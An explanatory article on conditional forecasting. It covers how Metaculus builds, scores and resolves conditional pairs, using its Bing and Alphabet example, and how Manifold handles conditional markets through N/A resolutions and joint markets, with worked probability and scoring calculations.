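# Conditional questions and conditional forecasting trees on Metaculus, Manifold and in AI-risk research

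## What a conditional question asks

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as how likely a recession is if the central bank raises interest rates. The answer is a *conditional probability*, written P(A|B) and read "the probability of A given B". Forecasting websites collect these probabilities and check them against events, and researchers have used them to find out why informed people disagree about the dangers of artificial intelligence.

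Metaculus is a website where several thousand people forecast answers to questions about science, technology and politics. Manifold is a website where users bet play money against one another on questions that users write. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys experts and skilled forecasters. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, summarises the approach in FRI's report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as asking people who disagree many conditional questions about one final outcome, then comparing which conditions matter most to whom.

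### The Bing and Alphabet pair

Metaculus launched conditional questions in February 2023, just after Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, its small rival to Google's search engine. In one example, Metaculus (2023) asked whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Bing's share of the search market looked like an important factor, so Metaculus asked for two forecasts instead of one. The site's forecasters thought Alphabet's fall was 56% likely if Bing reached 5% of the market by March 2024, and 44% likely if it did not.

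The *parent* is the question that supplies the condition, here the one about Bing. The *child* is the question that people forecast under each outcome of the parent, here the one about Alphabet. Metaculus calls the two forecasts together a *conditional pair*, and each half of the pair is a *branch*. The "if yes" branch assumes that the parent comes true, and the "if no" branch assumes that it does not. With B for the parent and A for the child, the community forecast P(A|B) = 56% and P(A|not B) = 44%.

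The usual definition, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, is a ratio:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) > 0.

If there are 1,000 equally likely futures, Bing reaches 5% in 100 of them, and Alphabet also falls below $1 trillion in 56 of those 100, then P(A|B) is 56%. The 900 futures in which Bing doesn't reach 5% are left out of the calculation. The proviso covers the case where the condition has zero probability, since there would then be no futures to count and the ratio would be undefined.

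### Why two ordinary forecasts are not enough

Separate forecasts of Bing's share and Alphabet's value do not show how a forecaster thinks the two are related. Metaculus gave this as the reason for the new format, noting that two forecasters can give the same numbers for both questions and still have very different ideas of the relationship.

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla all think Bing has a 20% chance of reaching 5% and Alphabet has a 40% chance of falling below $1 trillion. Ana believes that Alphabet's value depends on interest rates and advertising budgets, and that Bing hardly affects it. Ben believes that Google loses whatever Bing gains. Carla believes that Bing will reach 5% only if chatbots make searching far more popular, in which case Google will prosper too.

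| Forecaster | P(B) | P(A) | P(A\|B) | P(A\|not B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Ben | 20% | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| Carla | 20% | 40% | 20% | 45% |

Each row is consistent with the rules of probability. Ben's 40%, for instance, is 80% of his 20% plus 30% of his 80%. All three people give the same forecasts on the two ordinary questions, so they would earn identical scores. But if they learned that Bing had passed 5%, Ana would stay at 40%, Ben would jump to 80% and Carla would drop to 20%. With P(B) at 20% and P(A) at 40%, the "if yes" answer could be anything from 0% to 100% without breaking a rule.

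Working through conditional questions can also change a forecaster's own estimate. Molly gives the example of an expert who first puts some final outcome at about 10%. The expert then estimates how likely a related event is, and how likely the final outcome would be with and without it. Combining the three answers gives 13%. (For example, the related event could have a 25% chance, with the outcome at 40% if it happens and 4% if it does not, which gives 10% plus 3%.) The estimate changes because the expert has gone beyond a quick guess and spelled out part of the reasoning, not because anything has happened in the world. This doesn't show that the second estimate is more accurate.

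### Three quantities that look alike

The 56% in the launch example is the chance that Alphabet falls if Bing rises, not the chance that both happen. The chance of both, P(A and B), is at most P(B), because B has to happen too. In the thousand futures above, both happen in 56, or 5.6%, a tenth of the conditional figure. The gap widens as the condition becomes less likely. By the time the parent question, Metaculus' *Will Bing's search engine market share be at least 5% in March* (2023), closed, the community gave Bing a 0.5% chance. Had the 56% stood unchanged, the chance of both events would have been 0.28%. A high probability on the "if yes" branch therefore doesn't mean that the child is likely, because the condition itself may be very unlikely.

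P(A|B) is the probability a forecaster should give A on learning that B has happened, for whatever reason. Making B happen on purpose may affect A differently, so it is also a misreading to conclude from the 12-percentage-point gap between the branches that pushing Bing over 5% would make Alphabet's fall 12 points more likely. Suppose forecasters had in mind a court ruling that stopped Google from paying phone makers to set its search engine as the default. Such a ruling would help Bing and hurt Alphabet, so Bing reaching 5% would be a sign that the ruling had probably come. If Microsoft instead got Bing to 5% by giving gift cards to people who use it, Alphabet might be in no more danger than before.

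In its advice on writing a good conditional pair, Metaculus accepted pairs of events where one causes the other and pairs where a single factor drives both. Its suggestions included a pair on whether TikTok's American business would be sold if the United States did not ban the app, where political pressure could lead to either a ban or a sale. Yet Metaculus also described conditional pairs as a step towards measuring "the impact of particular events and policy decisions". Impact is a causal effect, and a pair of conditional probabilities does not measure it without further assumptions about why the condition came true.

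### Bets that are called off

The idea is much older than the websites. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, explained conditional statements as bets. As Baratgin describes it in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, a bet on "if B, then A" wins if B and A both happen, loses if B happens without A, and is called off if B does not happen. De Finetti used this to define conditional probability in a lecture at the Institut Henri Poincaré in Paris, published in 1937. Springer reprinted the English version, *Foresight* (1992), in a collection of landmark papers in statistics.

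Why does such a bet measure P(A|B), when an ordinary bet on both events does not? Take a ticket that costs q dollars. It pays $1 if B and A both happen and nothing if B happens without A, and the seller refunds the q dollars if B does not happen. The buyer gains 1 − q in the first case, loses q in the second, and comes out even in the third. The ticket is fair when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

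P(A and B) × (1 − q) = P(B and not A) × q.

Multiplying out the left side and moving the terms in q to the right gives P(A and B) = q × P(B), since B must happen either with A or without it. So q = P(A and B) / P(B), which is the definition of P(A|B). With the launch figures, the fair price is 56 cents whether Bing's chance is 10% or 0.5%. The refund makes this price conditional. If the buyer instead lost the money when Bing failed, the fair price at a 10% chance for Bing would drop to 5.6 cents.

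Manifold cancels every bet in a conditional market if the condition fails. Metaculus has no bets to refund, but it does the equivalent with scores. According to its general FAQ, when the parent question resolves one way, Metaculus *annuls* the branch for the other way, so nobody receives a score for that branch.

### Crowds, markets and scores

The two websites combine many people's opinions into a single number in different ways. In a *prediction market*, users buy and sell shares that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens. If a share costs 40 cents, someone who thinks the event is 55% likely has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, while someone who thinks it is 30% likely has a reason to sell. The price at which trading settles is treated as the market's probability, although it gives more weight to the opinions of those who bet the most.

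Metaculus asks people directly for their probabilities and takes the median, or middle value, giving recent forecasts more weight than old ones. If five equally recent forecasts are 10%, 20%, 25%, 40% and 90%, the median is 25%, and it would stay at 25% if the highest forecast rose to 99%. Forecasts are pooled in the hope that different people's mistakes will largely cancel, but this fails if the whole group errs in the same direction.

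In a market, bettors lose money on bad forecasts. A platform without bets needs a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into points. Some formulas reward dishonest forecasts. The Metaculus *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six, where the honest answer is 1/6, or about 17%. If the score is simply the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, the honest answer scores 0.72 on average and a false answer of 5% scores 0.80, so forecasters who want to win should exaggerate. Under a *proper* scoring rule, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score, on which Metaculus builds all its scores, is proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score less. On the die question, the honest answer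 averages −0.45 and the 5% forecast averages −0.54.

Properness matters for a conditional question because a forecast of the "if yes" branch should be the forecaster's honest view, even though the condition may never be met. In the launch example, Bing did not reach 5%, so Metaculus' rules annulled the "if yes" branch and left the "if no" branch to be judged against Alphabet's actual value. Metaculus' *Will Alphabet's (GOOG) market capitalisation fall below $1 Trillion by 2025?* (2023) resolved No in January 2025. A forecaster who stayed at the community's original 44% had given 56% to that outcome, which scores −0.58 on the logarithmic rule, while one who had said 20% would have scored −0.22. The forecasters' 56% for the "if yes" branch has no outcome to be checked against, so its accuracy cannot be known.

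### Coherent is not the same as correct

A forecast that no outcome can test must still fit with related forecasts. A set of probabilities is *coherent*, a term also due to de Finetti, if it obeys the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives his test, which is that someone's degrees of belief are incoherent if, treated as betting prices, they allow a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose a person gives Bing a 30% chance of reaching 5% and an 80% chance of falling short. At those prices, the person should be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Bing reaches 5%, and 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets together cost $1.10, but exactly one will pay $1, so the person is certain to lose 10 cents.

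The two beliefs about Bing contradict each other whether or not anyone offers a bet, and de Finetti saw incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. The contradiction remains even if the person declines to bet or profits from the same prices by luck, two possibilities that philosophers have raised as objections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

A forecaster who gave Bing a 90% chance of reaching 5% and a 10% chance of missing it was coherent but badly wrong. Coherence does, however, tie a conditional pair to the ordinary questions of whether Bing will reach 5% and whether Alphabet will fall. A person's overall forecast for Alphabet's fall has to be an average of the two branches, weighted by the chances of Bing succeeding and failing. With branches at 56% and 44%, it must lie between those two numbers. An overall forecast of 30% would be incoherent with them, whatever chance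 the person gave Bing.

A crowd's median forecasts on two questions, however, can come from different groups of people. The Bing question drew 225 forecasters and the Alphabet question 89, so at least 136 of the people who forecast the parent never forecast the child. Each forecaster could be coherent even if the published medians were not. One question about these platforms and surveys is therefore whether their published probabilities are consistent with each other. The other is whether those probabilities are useful, which depends on whether the tested branches turn out to be accurate, whether the answers show people what they actually disagree about, and whether anyone deciding what to do about B can rely on the probabilities.

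## How Metaculus builds, scores and resolves conditional pairs

People wrote conditional questions on Metaculus by hand before the site had a format for them. The research non-profit Ought experimented with matched pairs of these questions in its *Conditional series*. Ought reasoned that every decision involves a conditional forecast, as when someone buys a stock with some idea of what it will earn, and that conditional questions let people check what their forecasts imply about an event's effect. It also acknowledged that it is hard to tell from the answers what causes what. Metaculus' own format builds such pairs from existing questions and resolves them automatically.

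### From two questions to one score

To make a pair, a user selects "conditional pair" as the type on the question-writing page, then picks a parent and a child. According to Metaculus' current FAQ, both must be existing *binary* questions, which resolve Yes or No. For example, "Will Bing reach 5% by March 2024?" can be a parent, but "When will Bing reach 5% of the market?" cannot. Each question keeps its own resolution criteria, so the user doesn't have to write new ones, but a badly worded parent spoils every pair that uses it. Metaculus explained when it opened the format to users that moderators review each new pair before it appears in the site's question feed.

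Forecasters see the two branches side by side and enter a probability for each. The FAQ's example has "Will it rain today?" as the parent and "Will it rain tomorrow?" as the child. Suppose a forecaster enters a 60% chance of rain tomorrow if it rains today, and 20% if it does not. If it does rain today, Metaculus annuls the "if no" branch, along with the 20% forecast. If tomorrow is then dry, the child resolves No and the "if yes" branch automatically resolves No too, an outcome the forecaster had given a 40% chance.

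Metaculus scores this branch as it would any binary question. Its *Baseline score* rescales the logarithmic score so that a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. A forecast that gave a 40% chance to the outcome that happened scores −32, according to Metaculus' scores FAQ. The *Peer score* is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. Both scores are averaged over the whole time the question is open, and any period without a forecast counts as 0. If that forecast had stood for only half the time, its Baseline score would have been −16. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it, so a forecast on a ten-year pair needs renewing about once a year.

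### When the child resolves first, or a question fails

In the Bing pair, Alphabet could have fallen below $1 trillion in the summer of 2023, long before anyone knew Bing's market share for March 2024. The correct forecast on both branches would then have been 100%, and readers would have learned nothing from the pair about how the two companies' fortunes were related. Giving the parent an earlier deadline doesn't prevent this. One of the Metaculus launch pairs was about whether the United States would go to war with China by 2035 if China's GDP overtook America's by 2030, and such a war could start in 2028. The rain question avoids this problem because its child covers only the period after the parent's deadline.

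Metaculus' FAQ has no explicit rule for a child question that resolves before its parent. Under the stated rule, the child's resolution passes to whichever branch Metaculus has not annulled. Metaculus annuls neither branch before the parent resolves, so the pair probably does not resolve until both questions have. On ordinary questions, moderators can move the closing time back to when the answer was still uncertain, so that nobody earns points for forecasting old news. They would have to do the same for both branches of a pair, though the FAQ does not cover this.

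Metaculus resolves a question as *Ambiguous* when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. For example, one question asked whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv before 31 December 2022, with a threshold of 100 soldiers. Metaculus found no clear evidence of the number and resolved the question as Ambiguous. Metaculus doesn't spell out how such resolutions affect conditional pairs, but its general rules suggest what should happen. If the Kyiv question had been the parent of a pair, both branches should have gone unscored, because Metaculus annuls any conditional whose condition did not occur. If the child is Ambiguous or annulled instead, the branch whose condition occurred should take the child's resolution and also go unscored, because Metaculus doesn't score questions with either resolution.

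The "if yes" branch therefore assumes that the parent question *resolves* Yes, which is not quite the same as the event happening. For example, a forecaster on a Kyiv pair would have had to assume both that a hundred soldiers entered the city and that someone was able to count them.

### What Metaculus has added since the launch

Metaculus had launched conditional pairs by 20 February 2023 and let users create their own some time later. A Metaculus staff member who posts as christian (2023) announced the launch on the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 February, in *Metaculus Introduces New 'Conditional Pair' Forecast Questions for Making Conditional Predictions*. When a reader replied that he couldn't suggest a pair, a colleague answered the same day that only administrators could create them for now. The Forum date is more reliable than the dates on Metaculus' own announcement page, which cannot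 all be right because the introduction of conditional pairs is dated 26 February, ten days after the notice that users can now make their own.

Swapping the two dates on the page would fit this evidence. But the page appears to run from newest to oldest, and the notice about user-made pairs is above an update dated 31 March, so the change may have come as late as spring. The 31 March update added histograms, which show how many people gave each answer on each branch. The median alone can mislead, because if half the forecasters on a branch say about 10% and the other half about 90%, it may fall anywhere between the two groups, at a number hardly anyone believes.

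Another, undated notice announced that users could build pairs from the *subquestions* of a question group. A question group collects related questions on one page, such as whether an event will happen by 2025, by 2026 or by 2027. An author who wants to know whether the timing of the event matters can make the question for each deadline the parent of its own pair.

On 18 May 2023 Metaculus published christian's *Introducing Conditional Continuous Questions*, which extended the format to child questions whose answer is a number or a date. The parent stays binary, but the forecaster draws a probability distribution on each branch instead of entering one percentage. The forum version, christian's *Metaculus Introduces Conditional Continuous Questions to Explore Relationships Between Events* (2023), gave the example of whether SpaceX's Starship would reach orbit that year and when humans would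 reach Mars. A forecaster might centre the "if yes" distribution on 2040 and the "if no" distribution on 2048. A binary child such as "before 2035?" would miss most of that difference, since both distributions put most of their weight after 2035.

It is unclear whether Metaculus still offers these. Under its current FAQ, the child question must be binary. Metaculus has rewritten its whole website since 2023, and Chevalier, in *Predictions as Public Works Project*, wrote on the company's behalf that the new version had dropped or simplified some less-used features, without saying which.

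Pairs can count in tournaments, since one tournament consisted entirely of them. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) ran from 18 October 2023 to 31 December 2024, with one new conditional question a week and about 60 planned. According to *Metaculus Launches Conditional Cup to Explore Linked Forecasts* (christian, 2023), it opened with two pairs, and Metaculus promised to recognise a "champion of conditional forecasting" at the end. Someone who answered both branches of 60 pairs would have entered 120 probabilities and received at most 60 scores.

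Chevalier described pairs as a first step towards tools that would link several conditions into a tree. Users could then set one event to true or false and see how the probabilities of the other events change. The current FAQ describes no such tool. Metaculus has added a feature called *question links*, which its *News* page lists as experimental on 8 August 2025. A link records that one question bears on another, but forecasters don't give a probability for the second question under each answer to the first, as they do with a pair.

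Links therefore have no outcome of their own to score, and Metaculus has tried to test them indirectly. *Announcing the Question Links Contest for Metaculus's Spring Cup, $5k Prize Pool* (Hickman, 2026) offered $5,000 to people who linked questions in the Metaculus Cup, one of the site's regular tournaments. Metaculus gave each participant a forecasting bot that used that person's links, and ran a baseline bot that used none. When a bot changed its forecast on one question, the change informed its forecasts on the questions that followed from it. The prizes depended on how far each bot beat the baseline. Such a contest could show that someone's links, taken together, help a bot to forecast, but a bot could do well with a few good links among many useless ones. Hickman also expected the results to be noisy. As of 2026, the conditional pair is still the Metaculus format that asks directly for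 P(A|B).

### Honest forecasts and careful ones

Does it pay to be honest about a branch that Metaculus may never score? Let a be what a forecaster really believes about P(A|B), and b the same forecaster's belief about P(A|not B). The forecaster enters x on the "if yes" branch and y on the "if no" branch. The expected log score for the whole pair is

P(B) × [a ln x + (1 − a) ln(1 − x)] + P(not B) × [b ln y + (1 − b) ln(1 − y)].

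The entry x appears only inside the first pair of square brackets and doesn't affect P(B), so the best x is the one that maximizes the expression in those brackets. As x rises, that expression changes at the rate a/x − (1 − a)/(1 − x), which is positive when x is below a, zero when x equals a, and negative when x is above a. The forecaster therefore does best by entering x = a and, by the same argument, y = b. A small P(B) reduces the reward for the "if yes" branch but doesn't change the best answer.

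Forecasters have less incentive to study the evidence for a Yes branch when the parent is unlikely to resolve Yes. Suppose a forecaster who studied the evidence would reach the right probability, 70%, but instead glances at the question and enters 56%. If Metaculus is certain to score the branch, 70% earns −0.611 on average and 56% earns −0.652. The difference is 0.041 *nats*, the unit of a score that uses natural logarithms, or about 4 points of Peer score. If the parent has only a 2% chance of resolving Yes, the expected loss falls to about 0.0008 nats.

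| Chance that the parent resolves Yes | Expected loss from entering 56% (nats) | In Peer points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.041 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 0.021 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| 2% | 0.0008 | 0.08 |
| 0.5% | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The Bing pair ended up in the last row. A forecaster trying to climb the rankings would gain 200 times as much by correcting an error of the same size on an ordinary question.

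When a pair's parent question has a 2% chance of resolving yes, the "if no" branch gets scored nearly every time but takes almost no new thought. A coherent forecaster's "if no" answer lies within two percentage points of their ordinary forecast for the child question, so they can reuse that forecast almost unchanged. Nearly all of the expected reward therefore comes from the branch that adds least to what people already know. The "if yes" branch is usually why someone wrote the pair, but on average Metaculus can score it in only one of every 50 such pairs. That gives forecasters little chance to learn from their mistakes on that branch, and readers little evidence of how large those mistakes are.

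Metaculus already weights questions in tournaments, typically to adjust for questions that are closely correlated. It could also give unlikely branches more weight. Counting a 2% branch 50 times would restore the expected reward for forecasting it carefully, but if the condition came true, that branch could dominate the tournament scores, and the winner might owe more to luck than to skill.

Under the prize method that Metaculus introduced in March 2024, a forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total Peer score, and a negative total earns nothing. Squaring favours gambles, because a certain total of 100 squares to 10,000, while an even chance of 0 or 200 gives an average square of 20,000. A forecaster might therefore do better by exaggerating, even though the underlying score rewards honest forecasts. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when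 a tournament has enough independent questions, because good and bad luck then largely cancel. At least half the forecasts in a tournament of conditional pairs will never receive a score, so such a tournament needs more questions to meet that condition than its number of forecasts suggests.

The scoring system gives forecasters little incentive to take care on unlikely branches. That is a reason to expect careless answers there, but it doesn't prove that forecasters give them. Many people forecast on Metaculus because they enjoy it or care about the subject, and they may think harder about an interesting condition than the points justify.

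## How Manifold runs conditional markets

Manifold has no separate format for conditional questions, so creators write the condition into the rules of an ordinary yes-or-no market. For the Bing example, the creator would promise to resolve the market Yes if Bing reaches 5% and Alphabet falls below $1 trillion, No if Bing reaches 5% and Alphabet doesn't fall below $1 trillion, and N/A ("not applicable") if Bing doesn't reach 5%. This market covers only the "if yes" branch. Anyone who wants the other branch has to create a second market with the opposite condition.

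As of April 2026, Manifold's FAQ lists five market types: yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numeric markets, polls, and questions with a bounty for good answers. It describes no feature that links a conditional market to the ordinary markets on its two events, so their prices are consistent only if traders make them so.

People bet in *mana* (M), which they can buy but can't turn back into cash. A Yes share pays M1 if the market resolves Yes, and a No share pays M1 if it resolves No. Unless another user has left a standing offer, buyers trade with an *automated market maker*, a formula that raises a share's price as people buy it.

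### What N/A undoes

An N/A resolution reverses every trade in the market, including those of people who have already sold. Suppose a trader buys 100 Yes shares at 50% for M50, then sells them at 75% for M75. The trader can spend the M25 profit on other markets straight away. If the condition then fails, Manifold takes the M25 back, even if that leaves the trader's balance below zero. The Manifold user BoltonBailey (2025) gives this example in euros in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (futarchy is the idea of choosing policies by prediction market). BoltonBailey adds that a real-money platform could not let the trader withdraw the €25, because it might never get the money back.

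Under Manifold's 2022 *Guide to Market Types*, creators could resolve their own markets N/A at will, and an older edition of Manifold's FAQ listed conditional markets as a valid reason to do so. Now only moderators and staff can resolve a market N/A, and Manifold tells users not to create markets expecting them to do it. A creator who writes "resolves N/A if the condition fails" therefore needs a moderator or staff member to carry that out.

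Manifold announced the restriction while preparing to introduce real-money betting, and explained that traders had been cashing out profits that N/A resolutions later reversed. The real-money version ran only from September 2024 to 28 March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Manifold (prediction market)*, but the restriction has remained in place since.

### Who decides whether the condition was met

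The market's creator decides every resolution except N/A and may use personal judgement. In undated guidance, Manifold tells moderators to correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong but to leave one that is defensible, "even if poorly". If the creator has disappeared and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must agree on an interpretation; otherwise the market resolves N/A. Traders then get the same refund as if the condition had failed, although nobody has established that it did.

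People can dispute both whether a conditional market's condition was met and what the outcome was. If one tracker put Bing's share at 4.9% and another at 5.1%, the choice of tracker would decide whether the losing side lost its stakes or got them back, so the side losing on Alphabet would have a reason to argue for 4.9%.

The user dreev describes a crude version of this in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* Someone creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets heavily on Yes. The creator collects if aliens land, and otherwise starts a debate about what "aliens" meant and proposes N/A as the fair compromise. In dreev's view, N/A may be fair if the confusion was equally likely to arise whatever the outcome.

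Whether the losing side can get a market cancelled affects its price as well as its fairness. Suppose Alphabet has a 50% chance of falling if Bing reaches 5%, but the losing side gets the market cancelled half the times Alphabet doesn't fall. Out of 100 cases in which Bing reaches 5%, 50 resolve Yes, 25 resolve No and 25 are cancelled. Traders who expect this should pay 67% for a Yes share (50 out of the 75 that resolve) rather than 50%.

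Traders sometimes disagree about whether a market is conditional. In the discussion of dreev's post, two users disagreed about a market on whether the horse Forte would win the 2023 Kentucky Derby. Forte had been withdrawn on the morning of the race. One user thought that most people had read the question as "if Forte runs, will he win?" and wanted the market resolved N/A, which is the usual practice in horse-race betting. The other thought the answer was plainly No. If a horse has a 90% chance of running and a 20% chance of winning if it runs, the probability is 20% under the conditional reading and 18% under the plain one. If the horse had only a 30% chance of running, the probabilities would be 20% and 6%.

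Creators who can't count on N/A can still resolve a market to a percentage. If a market resolves to 70%, each Yes share pays M0.70 and each No share M0.30. *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules* promises that if the condition never happens, uncertain conditional questions will resolve to the market price, excluding any manipulation, as long as that price seems reasonable. A trader who bought Yes at 50% would then make M0.20 a share if the market resolved to 70%, even though the condition never happened.

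The drawback is that if the condition is unlikely, traders would mostly be betting on the closing price, and so on one another's opinions. Dreev points out that a trader with enough money to hold the price at 1% could be sure of a profit if the market were certain to resolve at that price, but doubts that many would risk it, because the condition might come true.

### Why a wrong price can last

A Yes share in a conditional market is de Finetti's called-off bet, so its fair price is P(A|B), however unlikely B is. The same algebra gives the profit to be made by buying a share at some other price q:

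expected profit = P(A and B) × (1 − q) − P(B and not A) × q

= P(B) × [P(A|B) × (1 − q) − (1 − P(A|B)) × q]

= P(B) × (P(A|B) − q).

P(B) multiplies the whole expression, so an unlikely condition shrinks the reward for correcting a price, just as it shrinks the reward for a careful forecast on Metaculus. A Manifold trader also has to put up a stake that could have earned a return elsewhere.

Suppose P(A|B) is 70% and the price is 50%, so each share costs M0.50. If B is certain, a share earns M0.20 on average, a return of 40%. If B has a 5% chance, it earns M0.01 on average, a return of 2%. A trader who could make 5% on other markets in the same time has no reason to buy the share.

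Let r be the return available elsewhere while the market is open. Buying Yes is worthwhile only if P(B) × (P(A|B) − q) / q is more than r. Buying No, which costs 1 − q, is worthwhile only if P(B) × (q − P(A|B)) / (1 − q) is more than r. These conditions set two limits on q, and nobody gains by correcting a price between them. The table gives the limits when P(A|B) is 70% and r is 5%.

| Chance of B | Expected return on Yes at 50% | Prices not worth correcting |
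|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 67% to 71% |
| 50% | 20% | 64% to 73% |
| 10% | 4% | 47% to 80% |
| 5% | 2% | 35% to 85% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 12% to 95% |

The price is therefore almost uninformative when the condition has a 1% chance of being met, even if every trader knows that the correct conditional probability is 70%. Many of the 2024 markets on how Kamala Harris would do with each possible running mate had this problem, since she was never going to pick most of them.

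The calculation assumes that traders don't mind risk and hold their shares to the end. In practice, some will sell earlier if others push the price their way, and some bet for fun. The range also depends heavily on how long traders have to wait. If they will know within a month whether B has happened, and the market resolves N/A promptly if it hasn't, most of them will have their money back after a month. With r at a twelfth of 5%, the range for a 5% condition narrows from 35–85% to about 65–72%. The true range is slightly wider, because in the rare case where B happens the stake is locked up until A is settled. Creators can therefore get a more sensible price on an unlikely condition by choosing one with an early deadline.

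Anyone can also add mana to the market maker's pool, which increases the amount a trader can win before the price moves, but not the return on each M1 staked. Manifold warns people who do this to expect a loss. However, an N/A resolution returns all mana, including the pool, so someone who subsidizes a market on an unlikely condition usually gets the subsidy back after the market resolves.

### Loans

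Manifold has lent traders back part of their own stakes while they wait for markets to resolve. Under the older scheme, it made an interest-free loan each day of 2% of whatever part of the stake it hadn't yet lent back. A trader who had bet M1,000 got M20 the next day, M19.60 the day after, and half the stake in about five weeks. The stated purpose was to make it worthwhile to bet on markets that wouldn't resolve for months or years.

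The current scheme is less generous to users with a large position in one market. Manifold still offers interest-free daily loans, now 1–3% of the value of a user's positions depending on their membership tier, but it caps the loans on any single market at 5% of the user's *equity* (the value of all their positions minus what they owe). A user with M10,000 in equity and M2,000 of it in one conditional market can borrow at most M500 against that market, leaving the other M1,500 tied up. Markets qualify for loans only once they are a day old and have more than ten traders, which excludes many small conditional markets.

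Paying members can borrow more at 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year, so borrowing for a year-long bet with an expected return of 2% would not be worthwhile.

### Dividing one price by another

Traders can avoid N/A by betting on combinations of the two events. BoltonBailey proposes a market with four kinds of share, exactly one of which pays M1. Suppose "A and B" costs M0.20, "B without A" costs M0.20, and the two shares that pay if B doesn't happen cost M0.30 each. The first two prices add up to a 40% probability of B, and dividing the 20% for "A and B" by that 40% gives a P(A|B) of 50%.

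A trader with M50 can still make the called-off bet by spending M30 on 50 shares of each outcome in which B fails and M20 on 100 shares of "A and B". The trader gets M50 back if B fails, M100 if A and B both happen, and nothing if B happens without A. A conditional market would pay the same on 100 Yes shares bought at 50%.

The difference comes when the trader sells. If P(A|B) rises to 75%, the trader can recover the M50 with a few more trades and keep shares that pay M25 if B happens. Those shares are worth M10 while B has a 40% chance, and the trader can sell them immediately. In a conditional market, the trader would receive M25 but have to return it if B didn't happen.

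When Manifold restricted N/A, it suggested this four-way design for conditional questions, which creators can build as a multiple-choice market. It also said it planned to add a dedicated type of conditional market, but the current FAQ lists none. The newsletter post *Decisions Marketwise* treats the two designs as equivalent. It describes joint markets as easier to bet on, because no money is tied up in a cancelled branch, and conditional markets as easier to read, because they require no calculation.

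The joint method can also go wrong because a small difference in the price of B can change P(A|B) a lot. If "A and B" is priced at 3%, P(A|B) is 75% when B is at 4% and 50% when B is at 6%, a difference in B's price that few people would notice on the site. If the two prices come from separate markets, the result can even exceed 100%.

For small errors, the error in the answer is roughly

[error in P(A and B) − P(A|B) × error in P(B)] / P(B).

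Dividing by a P(B) of 5% multiplies any error in the price of "A and B" by 20, while dividing by 50% doubles it. If "A and B" is at 30%, a price of 49% for B gives a 61% probability of A given B, and a price of 51% gives 59%.

Whether traders will remove these small errors depends on the direction of the error. In the earlier case, P(B) is 5% and P(A|B) is 70%, but the market implies a P(A|B) of 50% because "A and B" costs M0.025 instead of M0.035. Buying it earns M0.01 on average, the same as the conditional share did, but the stake is M0.025 instead of M0.50, so the return is 40%. The trader will almost always lose the stake, because it isn't refunded if B doesn't happen.

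Now suppose that "A and B" is correctly priced and the market implies 50% because "B without A" costs M0.035 when it should cost M0.015. To profit, a trader has to bet against this unlikely outcome, paying M0.965 for an expected gain of M0.02, which is again a 2% return. Joint markets make it much cheaper to correct a price that is too low, but prices that are too high can persist, as they do in conditional markets. BoltonBailey also acknowledges that shares in an option nobody expects to happen may have little liquidity.

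### One stake for several markets

Traders have also proposed various ways to keep conditional markets but let the same stake back bets in several of them. For example, four candidates to run a central bank might have chances of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, with a market for each on whether interest rates will be above 4% if that candidate gets the job. If all four prices are 50% and a trader thinks each should be 70%, betting M100 in each market takes M400. Of that, M300 is certain to be returned, since only one candidate can get the job. The expected profit is M40, or 10% of the M400.

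The trader can lose at most M100, so the platform could require a stake of only M100. The expected profit would still be M40, a 40% return, the same as without the condition. The market on the 5% candidate would contribute only M2 of that profit, but it would no longer require a separate stake, so even a small error in its price would be worth correcting.

The LessWrong post *Logical Share Splitting* proposes a general rule that would allow this. A trader could swap a share in X and a share in Y for a share in "X and Y" plus a share in "X or Y". Both pairs pay the same total: M2 if X and Y are both true, M1 if only one is, and nothing otherwise. Someone who bets on both branches of a conditional pair holds two claims to a refund, one that pays if B happens and one that pays if it doesn't. The rule would turn these into a share that can never pay and a share that always pays, so the platform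 could pay out the second immediately.

The post's author had not built such a system and knew of nobody who had, and Manifold's FAQ describes nothing like it. It would also do little for a trader with an opinion on only one unlikely candidate, because the return would still be 2% with no other bets to share the stake.

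## What coherence requires, and how a crowd can fail it

A conditional pair involves four probabilities: P(B) for the parent, P(A) for the child, and P(A|B) and P(A|not B) for the two branches. People enter these numbers separately, but the rules of probability allow only some combinations.

### Checking the four numbers

A can happen with B or without it, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those two cases:

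P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × P(not B).

This is the *law of total probability*. It makes P(A) a weighted average of the branches, which is why P(A) has to lie between them. It also means that three of the numbers usually fix the fourth. Solving for the parent gives

P(B) = [P(A) − P(A|not B)] / [P(A|B) − P(A|not B)].

If the forecast for Alphabet's fall is 56% when Bing reaches 5% and 44% when it doesn't, an overall forecast of 46% implies a 2/12, or about 17%, chance that Bing reaches 5%. An overall forecast of 40% would imply a chance of minus 33%, so it is incoherent whatever the forecast for Bing is.

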